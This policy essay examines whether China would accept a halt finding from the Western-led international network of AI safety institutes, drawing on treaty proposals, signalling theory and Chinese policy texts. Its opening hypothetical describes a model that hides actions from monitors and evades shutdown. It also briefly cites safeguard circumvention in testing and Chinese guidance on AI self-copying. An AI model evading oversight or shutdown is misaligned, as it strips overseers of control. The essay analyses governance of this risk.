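# Would China Accept Findings from a Western-Led Network of AI Safety Institutes?

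## The proposed halt authority and China's place outside it

AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain and the United States launched the first two in late 2023. Institutes or similar offices from nine countries and the European Union now work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Some proposals for an international AI treaty would let a network of this kind make a halt determination, a formal finding that AI risk has become unacceptable. The states in the treaty would then have to stop certain training. No body has this power today. China, a leading developer of advanced AI, does not belong to the Network.

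Suppose British and American testers examine a new American model and find that it hides its actions from monitors and works around attempts to switch it off. The Network concludes that loss of control is close, meaning that people will soon be unable to direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It calls on all governments to halt training runs above a certain size. Chinese officials took no part in the tests and cannot repeat them, because the American company does not share the model's parameters. Chinese companies have runs of that size under way. Beijing has to decide whether to believe the finding and, if it does, whether to stop those runs.

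### The conditional treaty

In *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, published in TIME magazine in November 2024, Otto Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory called for a treaty that would include at least the US and China. Its signatories would promise to halt potentially unsafe training inside their borders once AI came too close to loss of control. Training would continue until then, which makes the treaty conditional, unlike the general pause that the campaign group PauseAI wants. Under Barten's proposal, the institutes "set up in the U.K., U.S., China, and other countries" would have the difficult task of deciding how close is too close, although China had no official national institute at the time.

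A fuller version followed in March 2025 in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). Its procedure first screens for models that might be dangerous by counting the arithmetic operations used to train them, because capabilities tend to rise with that number. The institutes would choose the threshold and revise it. The paper proposes no figure, but the earlier treaty proposals it reviews would start regulating somewhere between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, and the EU's AI Act sets its threshold for "systemic risk" at 10²⁵.

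Developers of models above the threshold would face audits during training. The institutes, or other public bodies, would run the tests at intervals the institutes approve. They would need far more access than a customer has, because they would have to examine a model's inner workings, in the fullest case its trained parameters, and perhaps train it further to see what it can do. The institutes could also demand a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risks stay below a set level. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and management.

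The institutes should be "convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", whether from loss of control, some other malfunction or malicious use. If they determine that it does pose such a risk, the states in the treaty must ensure that its development pauses. These two standards leave a gap, because testers can be unconvinced that a model is safe without having determined that it is dangerous. Governments would probably argue most about models in that position.

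The institutes would judge whether a training run should stop, and governments would enforce that judgement, so only Chinese authorities would stop a run in China. Other parties could verify that it had stopped by using customs and financial data, remote monitoring of data centres, reports from cloud companies and on-site inspections. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might carry out the inspections, to reduce suspicion between states. Ideally, they would apply these arrangements to both military and civilian models.

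Two weaknesses in the proposal matter for China's likely response. Scholefield and colleagues give no rule for settling disagreements among the institutes, so it is unclear how much a Chinese institute's dissent would count. They also concede that testing AI models is an immature science. They cite the British institute's statement that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, and the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that evaluations may not show a system is dangerous either. A model that fails a test of some dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Righetti would design tests whose results leave policymakers no room for doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. It is harder to imagine such a trial for loss of control, which has not happened yet and which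 nobody would want to cause deliberately. A government that disliked a finding would therefore have respectable technical grounds for contesting it.

The proposal's discussion of China is brief. Scholefield and colleagues hold that the treaty can work only if both the US and China join. They add that institutes would probably have to recognise one another's results, since each may get deep access only to models from its own jurisdiction. Barten had already called China's acceptance of the treaty "a major geopolitical challenge" in the TIME article. In a 2025 article for the South China Morning Post, he wrote that the Network "leaves out China, which must be included". He also argued that after a deal the two powers could govern computing power on equal terms, replacing today's unilateral hardware controls.

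So the proposed treaty would not require China to obey a body it cannot join. China would be in that position only if the Network issued a warning before a treaty existed, which is possible now, or if negotiators based the treaty on the Network's current membership.

### What the Network is and does

The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and their mission statement described the members as technical organisations (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The United States was the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped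 "safety" from the name and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The Network is Western-led in the sense that the leading posts have gone to Washington and London, though four of the ten members are in Asia or Africa.

The Network's output is guidance. Around the launch, members reported on a first joint testing exercise and issued a statement on how to assess risk, according to the U.S. Commerce Department. They later agreed on a list of practices for automated evaluations, which NIST, the U.S. standards agency, published in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The Network's first full best-practice document coincided with its most recent meeting, in Seoul in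 July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the document, which advises independent evaluators on how to define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and decide what to log. Members plan to work next on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

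None of this comes close to the power to order a halt. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), written before the Network's first meeting, described it as a group of separate bodies with no formal decision-making procedure and no way to make companies comply. Among the members, only the EU's AI Office had significant regulatory powers. The Network has since gained a coordinator and agreed technical practices, but neither gives it authority over developers, let alone states.

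Adan and colleagues also advised the Network not to take a position on how much risk is acceptable, because that is more a matter of values than of measurement. This advice conflicts with the treaty, since a halt determination requires such a position. It combines a measurement, such as how many times out of a hundred a model evades shutdown, with a judgment that the model is too dangerous to continue. China could consistently accept the measurement and reject the judgment.

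### How China came to be left out

China sent a delegation led by a vice minister of science and technology to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. It signed the resulting declaration, whose signatories resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". Chinese representatives also attended the Seoul summit six months later, where the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed voluntary safety commitments for developers. But China did not sign the Seoul Statement, in which governments pledged to build the network of institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) traces these events up to the network's launch in San Francisco, where individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings but China was not a member.

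Nobody has published an official reason for China's absence. When the U.S. Commerce Department (2024) announced the San Francisco meeting, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of coordination with "our allies and like-minded partners". ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco* calls China the biggest AI power missing from the list and reports Raimondo as saying that officials were still working out which other scientists might come.

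The simplest explanation, that China had no institute to send, does not explain its absence well. That November, Elmgren and Guest pointed out in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that Kenya and Australia had not set up institutes either, yet both were invited. China's missing signature in Seoul cannot have been decisive, because Kenya had not signed either.

The remaining explanation is politics on both sides. Elmgren and Guest describe bodies in Beijing and Shanghai competing to become the national institute, which may have slowed any decision. They also suggest that Chinese leaders had little wish to copy an Anglo-American model, and still less to copy it and then be excluded. That fear was reasonable, since some US officials had reportedly opposed inviting China even to Bletchley, and Adan and colleagues note that Washington had raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI. American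 reluctance and Chinese hesitation would have reinforced each other, so asking which came first may be pointless. DigiChina's analysts considered much the same possibilities and concluded that the back story "remains unclear". China's perception of what happened probably matters more to its acceptance of findings than the true sequence does. At least one version of that perception was published before the launch, when Li and Li (2024), in *Can't leave China out of AI*, an opinion article in the state-owned China Daily, objected to Beijing's exclusion from the setting of global norms.

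Later events offer a partial test of the "no institute" explanation. In February 2025 a group of Chinese research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as the country's counterpart to the institutes abroad. If the lack of a counterpart had been the real obstacle, an invitation might have followed, but none has come to light. The test is only partial because, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), CnAISDA exists mainly to represent China in international discussions and does not appear to be set up to test frontier models.

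China's status has not changed since. UK AISI listed the same ten members in July 2026, and no report of China joining had appeared by early December. Both governments have put their effort elsewhere. China and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in the same month as the Seoul meeting, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that WAICO had 38 members by August and that Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries they could not belong to both camps.

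In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The Network has no role in this bilateral arrangement. U.S. consent is also in doubt, not just China's. In November President Trump rejected global regulation of AI while President Xi called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

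### Degrees of acceptance and kinds of finding

"Accept" is a loose word for what Beijing might do with a finding. It covers at least four degrees of commitment:

- Not disputing the finding. The Network publishes its report, the Chinese foreign ministry lets it pass without calling it a political manoeuvre, and Chinese companies go on training as before.
- Using it as evidence. Chinese officials or state experts cite the finding in their own arguments. Something close to this has happened with a warning from an individual. In June 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, cited the concerns of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about an AI "takeover" to explain why China needed a system for evaluating AI, as Elmgren and Guest recount.
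- Acting on it at home. The government orders Chinese developers to suspend the kind of training that the Network has warned about, under Chinese law and for as long as it sees fit.
- Being legally bound by it. China has ratified a treaty, the institutes make their determination, and China owes the other parties a pause even if its own experts disagree.

The treaty as written requires the last of these degrees of acceptance. A domestic order would stop the same computers, but Beijing could reverse it at any time and would not have to prove to anyone that it had issued one. The degrees need not come in sequence. A government might publicly denounce a foreign report and quietly tighten its own rules because of it.

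Whether China would accept a finding also depends heavily on whose model it concerns. China loses little by accepting a finding about a Western model. In November 2024, the American and British institutes reported that testers could routinely get around the safeguards on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by the US company Anthropic, as TIME noted in its coverage of the San Francisco meeting. Accepting that result without checking it would not have hurt any Chinese company, and a pause on such a model would help its Chinese competitors.

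When a finding concerns a Chinese model, only a Chinese company bears the loss, and the institutes making the finding belong to governments whose own companies compete with it. The evidence may be easier to check, though, if the developer has published the model's trained parameters (an "open-weight" model), because Chinese experts could then rerun the Network's tests on the same files. To test a closed Chinese model, the Network would need access that only the developer or the Chinese authorities could grant.

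Published descriptions of the proposed treaty are inconsistent about whether a finding of danger would stop everyone. The clause in Scholefield and colleagues pauses development only of the model that the institutes judge dangerous. Barten's article in TIME calls for signatories to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders, and Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* summarizes the treaty as a proposal "to pause AI". A finding about an American model would not affect Chinese training under the narrow clause, but under the broad version it would oblige China to stop its own companies based on tests of a model that no Chinese expert had been able to examine.

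## What theory says about accepting a rival's warning

Chinese officials could reasonably doubt a Network warning. Anyone who hears a warning from a rival has to ask whether the rival would have issued it even if there were no danger. If it probably would have, the warning carries little information, even if it is true. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, but they mostly had political advisers and international organisations in mind, so some of their assumptions fit the Network and China badly.

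### Talk that costs nothing

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model. A sender who knows something that a receiver does not sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The message itself has no direct effect on either side and the receiver cannot check it, so economists call it "cheap talk". The receiver knows what the sender wants and discounts the message accordingly. The paper shows that a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's will not report exactly what it knows, but will divide the range of possible facts into bands and reveal only which band the truth lies in. The receiver can learn more when the two sides' interests are closer.

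*Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out a simple version. Adapted to AI, the model places the danger anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants restrictions that match the danger, while the sender wants them higher by a fixed amount, b. The sender can credibly report only which band of values the danger falls in. At the boundary between two bands, it must be indifferent between the two messages, so each band is wider than the one below it by 4b. If b is 0.1, only two bands fit, below 0.3 and above 0.3. A receiver who hears "above 0.3" sets restrictions at 0.65, the middle of the band, whether the true danger is 0.35 or 0.95. Exaggeration therefore hurts the sender most when the danger is extreme, because it has no believable way to say so. Once b reaches 0.25, no message conveys any information.

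A halt is closer to a yes-or-no decision. Wolitzky notes that if the sender always wants the receiver to choose the same option, nothing it says can be informative. If Beijing believed that Washington wanted Chinese training to stop regardless of the danger, it would have no reason to listen to an unsupported warning. Communication requires that the two sides' interests partly align, and they probably do here, since Western governments would not want to stop their own companies for nothing.

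A receiver has less need to trust a rival when it can check the rival's evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A finding about an open-weight model comes close to verifiable disclosure, because Chinese experts can rerun the tests. The Network could still choose which models to test and which results to publish, so Beijing would want to know what the Network had left out. A finding about a closed American model is much nearer to cheap talk.

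### An example with invented numbers

Suppose one frontier model in ten is dangerous and the Network warns about 90% of the dangerous ones. Beijing accepts both figures but is unsure how often the Network warns about safe models. False warnings could come from technical mistakes or from a wish to slow Chinese companies down.

The example uses 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The last two rows of the table add a Chinese test that also detects 90% of dangerous models.

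| What Beijing assumes | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network warns falsely 5% of the time | 90 | 45 | 90 ÷ 135 = 67% |
| The Network warns falsely 40% of the time | 90 | 360 | 90 ÷ 450 = 20% |
| As in the row above, and a separate Chinese test with 5% false alarms agrees | 81 | 18 | 81 ÷ 99 = 82% |
| As in the second row, and a Chinese test that repeats half of the Network's false warnings agrees | 81 | 180 | 81 ÷ 261 = 31% |

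The danger and the Network's report are the same in the first two rows. Only Beijing's opinion of the Network differs, and that difference lowers its estimate of the chance of danger from 67% to 20%. If Beijing suspected a false-warning rate of 90%, its estimate would stay at the initial 10%, because it would expect the Network to warn about safe and dangerous models equally often.

If Beijing distrusts the Network but confirms the danger with its own test, it ends up more convinced than if it trusted the Network and ran no test. If the Chinese test finds no danger, a Beijing that distrusts the Network puts the chance that the model is dangerous at under 3%, while one that trusts the Network still puts it at about 17%.

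The gain depends on the Chinese test's errors being independent of the Network's. A Chinese laboratory has no motive to repeat a false warning that the Network issued in bad faith, but it could easily repeat an honest error if it borrowed the Network's test questions and software. Both tests might then classify the same harmless behaviour as an attempt to avoid shutdown.

On the simplest rule, a state halts when the probability of disaster multiplied by the loss from disaster exceeds the loss from halting. If those losses are 100 and 40, again invented numbers, Beijing halts at 67% or 82% and carries on at 20% or 31%. With these values, the Network's warning is enough on its own to make Beijing halt as long as Beijing suspects a false-warning rate below 15%.

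The decision depends on the size of the loss as much as on the suspicion. If Chinese leaders put the loss at 1,000, the original 10% chance would justify a halt without any warning, but if they put it at 30, even certainty would not justify one. The rule also assumes that a halt removes all of the danger. If American training continues and a Chinese halt removes only half of it, then with a 67% chance of losing 100, halting reduces the expected loss by about 33, which is less than the cost of the halt.

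### What a biased adviser is good for

A warning from a distrusted source can sometimes be worth heeding. *The Value of Biased Information* (Calvert, 1985) finds reasonable circumstances in which a rational decision maker with imperfect advice should favour like-minded sources. But an adviser's bias can make advice more useful when the advice goes against that bias. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies this to foreign policy and argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to harm in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

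By this logic, Beijing would find few calls for a halt more persuasive than one from a Chinese body known for promoting AI. A Network warning about an American company's model would also carry weight, because the American government has reason to protect that company. A warning from the Network about a Chinese competitor would carry much less.

Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, built on Calvert's work and calculated when a policy maker should ignore an objection. Their policy maker leans towards a project (here, continued training), and the adviser objects whenever the project looks bad by the adviser's own standards. A very hostile adviser objects to almost everything, including good projects, so beyond some level of hostility the policy maker rationally goes ahead anyway. That level is lower when the policy maker is keener on the project and higher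 when the policy maker is more uncertain about its effects. The paper also adds a sceptical parliament, which gives the policy maker a reason to choose an adviser whom the sceptics will believe. Chinese leaders privately convinced by a Network finding might likewise want a Chinese expert to present it to ministries and companies at home.

A hostile source can still provide information that friendly sources cannot. Park and Squintani (2024) study the trade-off a leader faces between consulting a like-minded adviser, whose information is imprecise or overlaps with the leader's own, and a more biased adviser, whose information is independent or better. Once China had good tests of its own, it might learn more from the Network's results than from another Chinese laboratory repeating the same tests.

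Reputation may also help. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) reports an experiment in which leaders could recommend joint investments that often benefited them more than their followers. The leaders protected their credibility by holding back some advice that might have been profitable. The Network could protect its own credibility in a similar way by publicly clearing Chinese models it had tested and found safe. But a halt determination might happen only once, and a government may think one large deception is worth losing its reputation.

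The harder case is a warning that fits the sender's suspected bias. Fang and Stone's *International Organizations as Policy Advisors* models this. An international organisation sees signs of a crisis and can sound an alarm. The organisation is tempted to exaggerate because the government alone bears the burden of responding. The government can make the decision itself or hand it to a domestic expert, who has better information than the organisation. If the burden of responding is very small or very large, the alarm makes no difference.

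Between those extremes, Fang and Stone reach the odd result that the alarm is credible only if the domestic expert is likely to be an activist who would demand drastic action whatever the facts. The organisation would not want to empower such an expert when there is no real danger, so the government can believe its alarm. If the expert is neutral or prefers inaction, the organisation loses nothing by exaggerating, so the government ignores it. The result also holds if the government merely consults the expert, which makes it easier to apply to an authoritarian state. Fang and Stone illustrate it with the World Health Organization's SARS warnings to China in 2003.

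Two of Fang and Stone's assumptions are doubtful here, so their theory gives weak grounds for concluding that China needs more alarmed experts of its own. The first is that the organisation giving the warning is worse off when a government takes drastic action without need. A rival's institute might serve a government that would benefit from such a mistake. The second is that the domestic expert knows more than the organisation. That is plausible for a Chinese company's model, but Chinese experts would know less than the Network about a closed American one.

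### Who gains from a halt

How much the Network's governments would gain from a false warning depends partly on who is ahead. If American companies are ahead of Chinese ones, a rule that halts training above a fixed size or level of ability would stop the American companies first, and Chinese companies could catch up by continuing to the same limit. Beijing might like such a rule even if it thought the danger was exaggerated.

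An order for everyone to stop immediately, by contrast, freezes the gap. The leader can keep using its better models, and it has the chips and experience to restart faster. A Chinese government that fully believed the finding might still object to those terms, so the wording of a halt could matter to Beijing as much as the evidence behind it.

The United States would lose most from a general halt when its companies are extending their lead and benefit most when Chinese companies are catching up. A warning that made an American company give up a growing lead would therefore be harder to explain without real alarm than one issued just as a Chinese company caught up, which would look convenient for the United States. China can see the timing for itself, so it would have some evidence of the Network's sincerity even without access to the tests.

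But loss of control over an American model could also harm people in China, so Chinese leaders who take that possibility seriously have reason to heed even a hostile source. The source also has reason to report a real danger, since staying silent would put its own population at risk. Beijing should therefore worry mainly about false warnings, so the worked example varies the false-warning rate and keeps the detection rate at 90%.

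None of this makes it attractive for China to stop alone. Both sides may be safest if both stop, yet each may prefer that only the other does. *Cheap Talk with Strategic Substitutability* (Venkatesh, 2017) shows that a sender can be fully honest under some conditions if both sides act and one side's action partly replaces the other's. Halts do not obviously replace each other in this way. If either country's model could escape control, a Chinese halt would still be needed after an American one.

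### Belief and fairness

In the models so far, Beijing knows what it wants and lacks only facts. In *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on expertise and international policy, Haas (1992) argues instead that governments facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know where their interests lie, and that they learn this partly from experts. He calls these experts an "epistemic community", a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a practical policy goal. Members may work in different countries and influence one another through conferences, journals and joint research.

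If Chinese and Western AI scientists formed such a community, Chinese advisers might reach the Network's conclusion by their own standards and present it to their government as their own judgment. Washington's motives would then matter less. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) describes an encouraging precedent from the Cold War, when American experts played a key role in spreading ideas about nuclear arms control internationally, even though they were divided into factions with some common ground.

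Haas cautions that the distribution of power between states still strongly affects what governments do with expert advice, and that leaders may seek advice that justifies what they already wanted to do or use statistics to defend a policy of waiting. In his account, political considerations tend to determine the decision when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts are divided. Both conditions could easily apply to loss of control. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observes that most later research focuses narrowly on groups of scientists and examines single cases. Such research is a weak basis for estimating how often experts change a government's mind.

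A finding can also fail to influence a government that believes it. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) draws on cases in water management, farming research, climate forecasting and fisheries, and concludes that information needs enough of three qualities at once. Information is salient if it is relevant to a decision that someone has to make, credible if that person thinks it meets scientific standards, and legitimate if they see the process behind it as fair and attentive to different interests. The paper cites the early Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gave priority to credibility. Participants from developing countries questioned the lack of scientists and perspectives from their part of the world.

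A halt warning would be relevant to Beijing, but it could be credible without being legitimate. Chinese engineers might repeat a test, get the same result and tell their government that the Network was right. The government could still refuse to let a body that had excluded China decide when Chinese companies must stop. Admitting China, unlike providing more data, might overcome that objection, but Cash and colleagues warn that wider participation can make the science look political and therefore less credible.

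Legitimacy and credibility may have to come from different arrangements. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security* describes regional hubs that supplied satellite data. The hubs gained legitimacy from being housed in respected local institutions and credibility from working with leading scientists.

In the halting rule, credibility raises the probability that Beijing assigns to the danger. A lack of legitimacy can be treated as adding to the cost of halting, because obeying outsiders would hurt Beijing's status and set an unwelcome precedent. If that raises the cost from the earlier 40 to 70, the trusted warning at 67% no longer justifies a halt, but the independently confirmed one at 82% still does.

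Credibility may be enough for China to use a finding as evidence or to act on it at home. Legitimacy matters more when findings are legally binding, because a state that ratifies the treaty has to accept the procedure before there is any test result to persuade it.

### Who has to stop

Findings fall into three kinds according to who has to stop: the developer of one Western model, the developer of one Chinese model, or everyone.

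Beijing could most easily accept a finding that stops only a Western model, because the warning goes against the interests of the governments behind the Network. Procedural fairness would matter little, since China would not be asked to do anything. But acceptance would reveal little about Beijing's trust in the Network, because Beijing might welcome a pause for Chinese companies' competitors whether or not the finding was true. It might also hesitate to praise a procedure that the Network could later use on a Chinese model.

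When the finding concerns a Chinese model, almost all of these incentives reverse, and the warning fits the bias that Beijing suspects. Shared danger still gives Beijing a reason to investigate, and here Chinese experts are well placed to do so, since the authorities can probably obtain access even to a closed model. The theory suggests that Beijing would treat the Network's warning as a reason to run its own tests, and would act on the results of those tests.

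A general halt is the hardest to judge. It would cost American companies money, which makes the warning more credible, especially if Washington stops them before asking Beijing to do the same. China also has more reason to halt when everyone else does, because less of the danger remains. But the evidence may come from a closed American model, in which case Chinese leaders could not check it, and an immediate stop would preserve the American lead.

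The theory does not provide the numbers needed to settle the question. In the example, Beijing's decision changes when the suspected false-warning rate passes 15%, but nobody outside the Chinese government knows what rate its officials would assume, and the officials may disagree. Most of these models also treat a government as a single decision maker, but in China the people who judge the danger may not be the people who would bear the losses from a halt. Theory also cannot show how seriously Chinese leaders take loss of control. If they thought the possible harm to China was smaller than what it would lose by stopping, even a Chinese test that confirmed the danger would not persuade them to halt.

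## What the Chinese government has said and signed

Chinese officials have said since 2023 that AI must stay under human control, so they at least profess to take the danger seriously. They have said much more about which states should write the rules for AI and which groups should not. But the main Chinese policy texts name no body that may declare AI too dangerous to continue. Readers have to infer who Beijing thinks may judge AI risk from passages written mostly with trade and diplomatic standing in mind.

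The documents also carry different levels of commitment. Initiatives, action plans and position papers are proposals that bind nobody, including China. Governments sign summit declarations, but these create no legal duty. The only treaty among the documents is the agreement that founded WAICO.

### Equal rights and "exclusive groups"

President Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Beijing still uses it, and submitted the same text to a UN panel on science and technology in November 2025 (China 2025). The text opens by describing AI governance as a common task for all countries, with the fate of humanity at stake.

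Under the Initiative, all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". Countries that supply AI abroad should "respect other countries' national sovereignty". *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* traces Beijing's current doctrine to this phrase. China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and it supports talks at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. It also favours a system for testing AI and grading its risks, but does not specify who would run it.

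Beijing objects to exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. The Network publishes advice on test design, which doesn't obstruct anyone, but the objection would apply almost word for word if the Network's ten members told Chinese companies to stop training.

China's signatures at the AI summits fit this position fairly well. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, China and the other signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but each country would make its own policies. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies to cooperate on testing models before release.

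In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work out thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks, including the risk from models that can evade human oversight. Their statement is the closest of the summit texts to a halt determination. China took part in the summit but did not sign. It did sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a later summit, in Paris in February 2025, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

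China has signed texts that describe the danger or promise wide participation, but not those in which a mostly Western group began to organise testing or set thresholds. The reason is not clear from the signatures alone. China may never have had the chance to join the testing group at Bletchley, but it had representatives at the Seoul summit, so it seems more likely to have chosen not to sign there.

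### Loss of control in the documents of 2025

The Chinese government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The text in Digital Watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists "respecting sovereignty" second among its principles, after serving people and before development and security. The section on safety calls for regular risk assessments, a testing and evaluation system, and sharing information about threats. The plan treats the United Nations, including its planned scientific panel on AI, as the main place for international work.

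Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, reviewed the conference in its *Special Edition* and judged the safety proposals detailed but their implementation unclear. The main gap for a halt determination is institutional, because the plan envisages tests but does not settle whether one country would accept a result from another's laboratory.

The most direct official language on loss of control is in a more technical document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. A national standards committee and China's computer emergency response centre issued it as voluntary guidance. The framework does not rule out a sudden jump in the intelligence of AI systems, after which they might acquire resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and compete with people for control. It suggests grading risks by what a system is for, how capable it is and how widely people use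 it.

That is close to the danger the Network would have to establish, so a Chinese official who wanted to take a warning seriously could cite a Chinese document in support. It would be harder to use the framework to justify a particular halt, because it describes loss of control as something that may happen in future and sets no level of capability at which training should stop. Beijing could agree with the Network about what loss of control is and still dispute that any existing model is near it.

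### Digital sovereignty

In July 2026 the Chinese delegation submitted a position paper to the first full meeting, in New York, of a new UN forum on the security of information technology. The foreign ministry's announcement, *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), presents "digital sovereignty" as a new principle that follows China's older principle of cyber sovereignty and extends to AI. Cyber sovereignty concerned each state's authority over the internet within its borders.

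In *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), the ministry says that every country has the right to choose its own path of AI development and its own AI products, and that "no country should be forced to take sides". It also asks states to avoid "exclusionary arrangements" and "over-securitization", which means treating ordinary technology as a security threat.

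In the passage most relevant to the Network, the ministry says that private companies should not take over the role of states, that "small-circle governance" should not replace international governance, and that no country should "unilaterally impose rules on others". It does not say how many members a group needs to avoid being a small circle. A ten-member body without China would almost certainly count as one, especially with Washington and London in its leading posts. Kenya's and Singapore's membership would help the Network's case a little with other developing countries, but probably not with Beijing.

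The same paper also contains the strongest evidence for supporters of a shared finding. The ministry wants countries to promote global standards and a global system for "testing and assessing the risk levels" of large AI models. A government would have no reason to propose this if it thought each state should judge AI risk entirely alone. But the proposal is only one sentence in a paper about cybersecurity, and it goes on to call for AI to be a shield for cybersecurity. The ministry may have been thinking more of AI-assisted hacking than of loss of control, which the paper does not mention.

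China could accept global testing without giving up sovereignty if governments agreed on the tests together and each decided what to do about the results. Under the proposed treaty, however, a finding by the institutes would trigger a duty to stop. A sovereign state can take on such a duty by ratifying a treaty, so Chinese doctrine does not rule out a binding agreement, but it gives Beijing grounds for rejecting one that others wrote.

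### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

WAICO, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025, is China's main attempt to build an institution on this doctrine. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the 29 countries that signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

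The foreign ministry summarised the agreement in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Its purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The summary lists no powers, such as testing models, inspecting companies, issuing decisions that bind members or declaring a risk unacceptable.

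The closest reference to a testing role is a remark that ministry spokesman Lin Jian made the next day. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), Lin says China will work with others to align "governance rules and technical standards". Common standards could eventually include common tests. When a reporter asked how WAICO would relate to the UN's own work on AI governance, Lin replied that China was committed to governance under the UN framework, but he did not say how the two would divide the work.

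China's firmest promises at the launch concerned access to AI. In his speech at that year's World AI Conference, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years. He also promised centres for applying AI with six regional and international groupings, including the African Union and BRICS, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. According to the ministry's summary, he asked governments to become more aware of risk and to keep AI "secure and controllable", but he did not announce a similarly detailed programme for this.

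WAICO is also unfinished. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European standards project in China, described WAICO's leadership and governance as unsettled after the signing. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that in November China became the first of the 38 founding members to approve the agreement, through its legislature's standing committee. The organisation was then still preparing to become fully operational, with a focus on practical partnerships and building capacity in poorer countries.

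For now, WAICO could not produce a rival assessment if the Network announced that a model was out of control, but its existence could still affect China's answer. Before July 2026, a Chinese diplomat who rejected the Network's authority could point only to the United Nations as the proper place for such a decision. Now the diplomat could also point to WAICO, which is based in Shanghai and has 38 signatories. The United States is not a member, and a WAICO finding that American companies must stop would presumably be as unwelcome in Washington as a Network finding would be in Beijing.

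American policy has made cooperation between the two camps harder. ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026) reported in August that the State Department planned to send a letter to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. In the letter, the department would stress commitment to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains for advanced AI, and treat membership of competing initiatives as a possible conflict. Kazakhstan had joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. China replied that making countries choose would slow progress everywhere and serve nobody.

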